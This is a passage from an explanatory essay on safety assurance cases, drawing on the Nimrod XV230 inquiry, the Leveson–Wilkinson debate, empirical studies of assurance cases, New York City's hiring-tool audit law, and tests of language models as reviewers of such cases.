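Safety engineers have traditionally distrusted frequent updates to an assurance case. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the older view that an argument that needs updating after the system has been in operation was invalid to begin with. This is too strict for a claim that was true of version 3.2 but not of 3.3. But it is a fair warning against raising a threshold whenever an indicator crosses it, because the original argument may have been wrong.

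The stronger objection to Zhao's framework is that it replaces human approval of changes with an automated policy, while an assurance case is valuable because people have thought it through. Kelly and McDermid insist that software alone cannot assess the impact of a change. Their tool marks everything the change might affect, and an engineer decides which marks matter and, they suggest, records why the others were dismissed. Somebody also has to notice the change in the first place. For example, if train drivers cancel the buzzer without thinking, the data that engineers planned to collect may not show it.

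Zhao's chatbot probably made more errors because users had begun to ask about topics the library covered poorly. Restoring the previous version would not improve that coverage, so the errors would probably continue. An engineer who read some of the wrong answers might have seen that the library needed new documents.

Still, comparing 600 flags with 600 labels takes no judgement, and people who had to do it every week would soon do it badly. Judgement is needed to choose the tests and interpret unexpected results. In the Fibresolve plan, people chose the permitted changes, the tests and the margin before the update existed, so automating the tests would have removed very little judgement. Zhao also proposes that some releases should require a review signed by an expert, which the software could not replace. The review would help only if the expert has time to examine the evidence. After a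 hundred satisfactory reports, she may sign the next one as quickly as the official who confirmed a flag in 40 seconds.

The city could let software block a release but require a named person to approve each release and any change to a claim or threshold. That person should also be able to overrule a block in an emergency, because blocking version 3.3 leaves version 3.2 in use, with any faults that 3.3 was meant to fix.

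## Do assurance cases and records improve systems, and when do they mislead?

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached a duct as hot as 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay where it started had no automatic extinguishers. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had listed this hazard and rated it "Tolerable".

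The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and regarded the safety case as the best chance to find it. Preparing the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

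Three organisations shared the work, and each could have caught the error. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed the fire risk as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. BAE later accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised, in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

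Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft were now older, the air force had used them much more heavily since the late 1990s, and for their first 20 years they had lacked the permanent refuelling equipment that probably caused the overflow. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

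Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, and listed a dozen of them again in a speech to nuclear engineers. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes consultants who wrote about aircraft they might never have visited and padded their reports to give them a "thud factor". Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones. Writers described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring decades of wear. Very few people at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed. He also warned about diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, some of them yards long, because they begin with the goal of showing that the system is safe.

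Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write short "risk cases" themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He noted that December that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority. He still calls safety cases "invaluable". The Nimrod's safety case helped to hide the danger, but he concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss, so both sides of the debate can cite his findings.

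### Looking for support instead of danger

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises the task of writing a safety case, not just poor workmanship. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe starts with that conclusion and looks for evidence to support it. The engineer may sincerely overlook evidence against it, and the finished argument won't show what was missed. Writing the case after the design is complete adds to the pressure to find the system safe, because changing the design is then expensive.

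A regulator may not correct this bias. Leveson has suggested that officials who read a persuasive case can adopt its writer's way of thinking when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014) asked on an engineers' mailing list why, if this bias is such a big problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American authorities. One possible answer is that those engineers mostly check designs against detailed standards, which leave less room for persuasion.

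Leveson also doubts that safety cases work. She found few rigorous studies of them, and wrote that some industries using them "have experienced much higher accident rates", giving offshore oil as an example. She contrasts these industries with the US Navy's nuclear submarines, which follow strict common rules. The Navy introduced its present safety programme after the Thresher sank in 1963, and has lost no submarine certified under it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" that can develop without such discipline, in which staff write elaborate safety arguments and have little time left to improve safety.

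Wilkinson, who had helped develop Britain's offshore regime after the Piper Alpha disaster, answered Leveson in a review he revised in 2014. He pointed out that she gave no source for the higher accident rates, and that the published North Sea figures did not support her claim. But the figures he cited begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents either. He also thought the submarines were a poor comparison. One navy runs a few similar classes of boat, whereas many companies run offshore installations of very different designs, so common rules would be much harder to write for them.

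His main reply to the charge of bias is that a strong regulator challenges the case. He thought Leveson had neglected this and relied too much on the Nimrod, a seriously flawed example. He was defending a regime he had helped to build, but the distinction between weak and strong review matters. The Nimrod's adviser did not read the reports, so we can learn little from that example about what happens when an inspector reads them closely and can stop the work.

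Both accept that the effect on accidents is very hard to measure. Suppose one major accident happens in every 1,000 platform-years, and safety cases halve this rate. A study would need about 47,000 platform-years with safety cases and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 300 platforms in each group, that would take more than 150 years. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson warns that they are a poor guide to the risk of explosions.

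Richard Hawkins accepts much of the criticism in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* and proposes a method that changes when people look for faults. After each round of breaking a claim into smaller ones, the writer must ask what might make the argument wrong, now or later in the system's life, before continuing. People outside the team review the case, several times during development if necessary, and the last stage deals with later changes to the system.

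Hawkins also separates three arguments that writers often mix. The risk argument contains only what bears directly on the causes of a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the testers, and the operational argument covers whatever depends on the people running the system. If the Nimrod risk argument had been written this way, the hot duct would have had its own claim, and a reader would have seen that nothing supported it. The method is plausible, but the paper does not test whether it produces better cases. A team that thinks its aircraft is "safe anyway" could also treat the search for faults as a formality.

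### What researchers have measured

Most of the evidence for safety cases is practitioners' opinion. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

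In a later study, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people who work on software for cars, railways, aircraft and medical devices, and interviewed the nine who agreed. Seven said that the clear structure of assurance cases helped developers and assessors communicate. Three, including both software developers, said that writing the argument made a team think more rigorously. One safety analyst said that as he wrote down an assumption, he would notice it and realise he had to ask whether there was any evidence for it.

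The participants then rated the importance of the benefits from 1 to 5. Communication and clearer thinking both averaged 3.86, and ease of use averaged 3.14. These averages fit seven answers, not nine, so two people may not have replied. The worst difficulty was navigating a large case, followed by keeping it up to date. Some participants shared Leveson's worry that a manufacturer could leave out an awkward subject. The study is useful for learning how a case might help, but people who agree to an hour's interview about assurance cases probably like them more than most engineers do.

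In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues used real safety cases to classify the fallacies in safety arguments, including circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. A reviewer can miss these faults even when every document the case cites is genuine. However, a system can be safe even if the argument for it is fallacious, and counting fallacies does not show how many accidents a better argument would prevent.

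In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques for calculating confidence and looked for a case in which each gave an implausible answer. They found one for nine of the techniques. Of the other three, two had no reproducible worked example, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

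The table gives the results for one technique. The system in the example is safe only if its engineers have dealt with every hazard.

| Version of the argument | Calculated support for "the hazards are dealt with" |
|---|---|
| 21 hazards, with fairly good evidence on each | 0.801 |
| The same, but the evidence on one hazard is almost certainly insufficient | 0.765 |
| The same again, but the first 19 hazards are described as a single hazard | 0.079 |

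The confidence figure hardly falls when the evidence on one hazard collapses, because good evidence on the others makes up for it, even though a single uncontrolled fire hazard can cause the loss of an aircraft. Merely grouping the hazards differently then reduces the figure almost to zero, although the system behaves exactly as before. In another technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%.

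Graydon and Holloway also examined the evidence offered for the twelve techniques. The closest thing to an experiment involved 31 master's students, who judged how strongly a conclusion followed from its premises. When students repeated a judgement, their answer typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale, and the technique's predictions were off by about as much. This is encouraging, but the same answers had been used to set up the technique, and the students might all have judged the arguments badly. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts who saw a presentation agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but nobody checked whether it did.

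None of this compares similar projects with and without an assurance case. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins admit that the evidence for the method's value is poor, even though they work on safety cases at York and have helped develop guidance that others use. They say better evidence is hard to get because companies keep most cases confidential, few organisations fund the research, and managers are unlikely to approve assuring the same expensive system twice. Different systems are rarely similar enough to compare, so a good result might be due to the assurance case, a careful chief engineer, or a simple design.

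They add that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either. They find it more useful to ask whether money spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere, for instance on further tests or on meeting a detailed standard. The answer probably varies, so they want researchers to study how a case changes what people do. If a case works by making engineers notice unsupported assumptions, observers should see the design change while the engineers are writing the case. If the design has not changed by the time the case is finished, that explanation fails, at least for that project.

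### An audit law that few employers visibly followed

Governments can also require a much simpler record than an assurance case. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated tools that help employers choose among applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex and race each year, and must publish a summary. The auditor compares the share of each group that the tool selects. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish this ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

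In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these records at 391 employers. Eighteen employers, about 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice applicants are supposed to see.

The 373 employers for which the students found no audit did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and in practice the employer decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Nearly all the audits that the students did find reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. An employer with a worse ratio had good reason to drop the tool or to decide that the law did not apply, so the published audits may overrepresent tools with good ratios.

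In 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office audited the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. The department relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

Both investigations show that a duty to publish records has little effect if the organizations bound by it can decide that it does not apply to them and nobody checks, though neither measured whether hiring had become fairer. A city could fix much of this by requiring every large employer to file a one-line statement that it does or does not use such a tool. An inspector could then prove that an employer had filed a false statement.

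### When arguments become cheap

Until recently, a long safety case at least showed that someone had spent months on it. Language models can now draft claims, arguments and possible defeaters in minutes, and researchers are testing them on most of the other work a case involves, including its review.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review the text of four published assurance cases. The models judged whether each case's evidence bears on the main claim, whether the notation is correct, whether the argument is complete enough to understand, and whether it survives criticism. Some prompts gave only the task, others added step-by-step instructions, and others also included an example review. Running every combination of model, case, criterion and prompt type five times produced 960 reviews. Because there is no agreed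 set of correct reviews to compare them with, one of the paper's authors rated them all from 1 (best) to 5.

Instructions made a large difference. GPT-4o averaged 3.6 with the plain prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged just under 2 with the instructions and the example. In the assurance case for a pump that delivers painkillers, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported a claim about preventing overdoses, a gap that a reviewer should catch. Two claims in the same case had the same label, and Gemini listed both as lacking evidence, although one had it.

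The models' explanations were usually clear, but their advice was less useful. It often criticized outside documents that the models had not been given, and it did not consistently identify the parts of a case that the writers had marked as unfinished. Agreement between the models' scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is a rough estimate from only four cases, but a developer could probably have got a better score by choosing another model.

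All four models are old, and current ones, which are far more capable, would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a model that is given only the text of a case still cannot detect facts the text omits, such as that the test was run on last year's software or that mechanics have been wiping up leaking fuel for years.

Better models also make it easier to present a bad assurance case in good prose. Yu and colleagues describe how human reviewers of long cases can end up checking the presentation because finding the argument is so tiring. They mention an air traffic control case of more than 500 pages, with nearly 400 supporting documents. At ten minutes a page, the main text alone would take two working weeks to read. If the reviewer objects, a developer with a good model could send back fifty fluent pages that afternoon, which would take another full day to read. Reviewers used to be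 able to treat clumsy writing as a clue that nobody had thought a point through, but that clue is disappearing.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that writing a case by hand may be valuable because it makes engineers understand their system. The analyst who caught his own assumptions while writing would not have caught them if a model had filled the gap with a plausible sentence. Developers might do better to write the main argument themselves and use models to look for flaws in it. A model could check every night whether each test report supports the claim that cites it, which people do badly when there are 400 documents. An engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes by opening the report, but it would be dangerous to treat the absence of an alarm as approval.

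### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs a clear role and proper briefing as well as formal independence. QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but nobody had made its role clear, and the person it sent to the critical meeting was poorly briefed. Money can also weaken independence. New York employers hire their own auditors, and an auditor known for unfavourable findings may get less work. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the reviewer and charging the developer.

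The reviewer also needs access to more than the case. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was actually happening. Talking to the Nimrod's mechanics might have been more useful than reading more documentation, since the fleet had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s. For an AI system, access would include the failed tests, the raw data behind the successful ones, and permission to run new tests that the developer has not seen. More documents alone would not help, since they can overwhelm the reviewer.

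Reviewers need enough time before the launch decision. The Nimrod's safety case was handed over and signed off in an afternoon PowerPoint session. If the launch date is already public, a reviewer who finds a serious problem on the last day will face great pressure to call it tolerable. A developer can avoid this by starting the review while the design can still change, and by agreeing to postpone the launch if an answer to an objection is late.

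Finally, someone must have the power to reject a case and be safe in using it. Wilkinson attributes part of the British and Australian regimes' quality to the standing and pay of their inspectors. The Nimrod team had the formal power to withhold its signature but did not expect to need it. A reviewer who has never rejected a case may have seen only good ones, or may be approving them regardless of quality.

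Regulators could measure how well reviewers find faults in assurance cases by planting some. Suppose an agency adds 20 serious errors to an old case, such as a hazard marked "open" or a test of the wrong version, and gives it to reviewers who don't know about them. If they find 15, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from about 51% to 91%. That range is wide, but no one had even this estimate for the Nimrod's reviewers. The same test would work for language models, and for comparing a structured argument with ordinary documents. Within weeks, it could show whether assurance cases help people find the faults that cause accidents, though not whether the cases prevent accidents.
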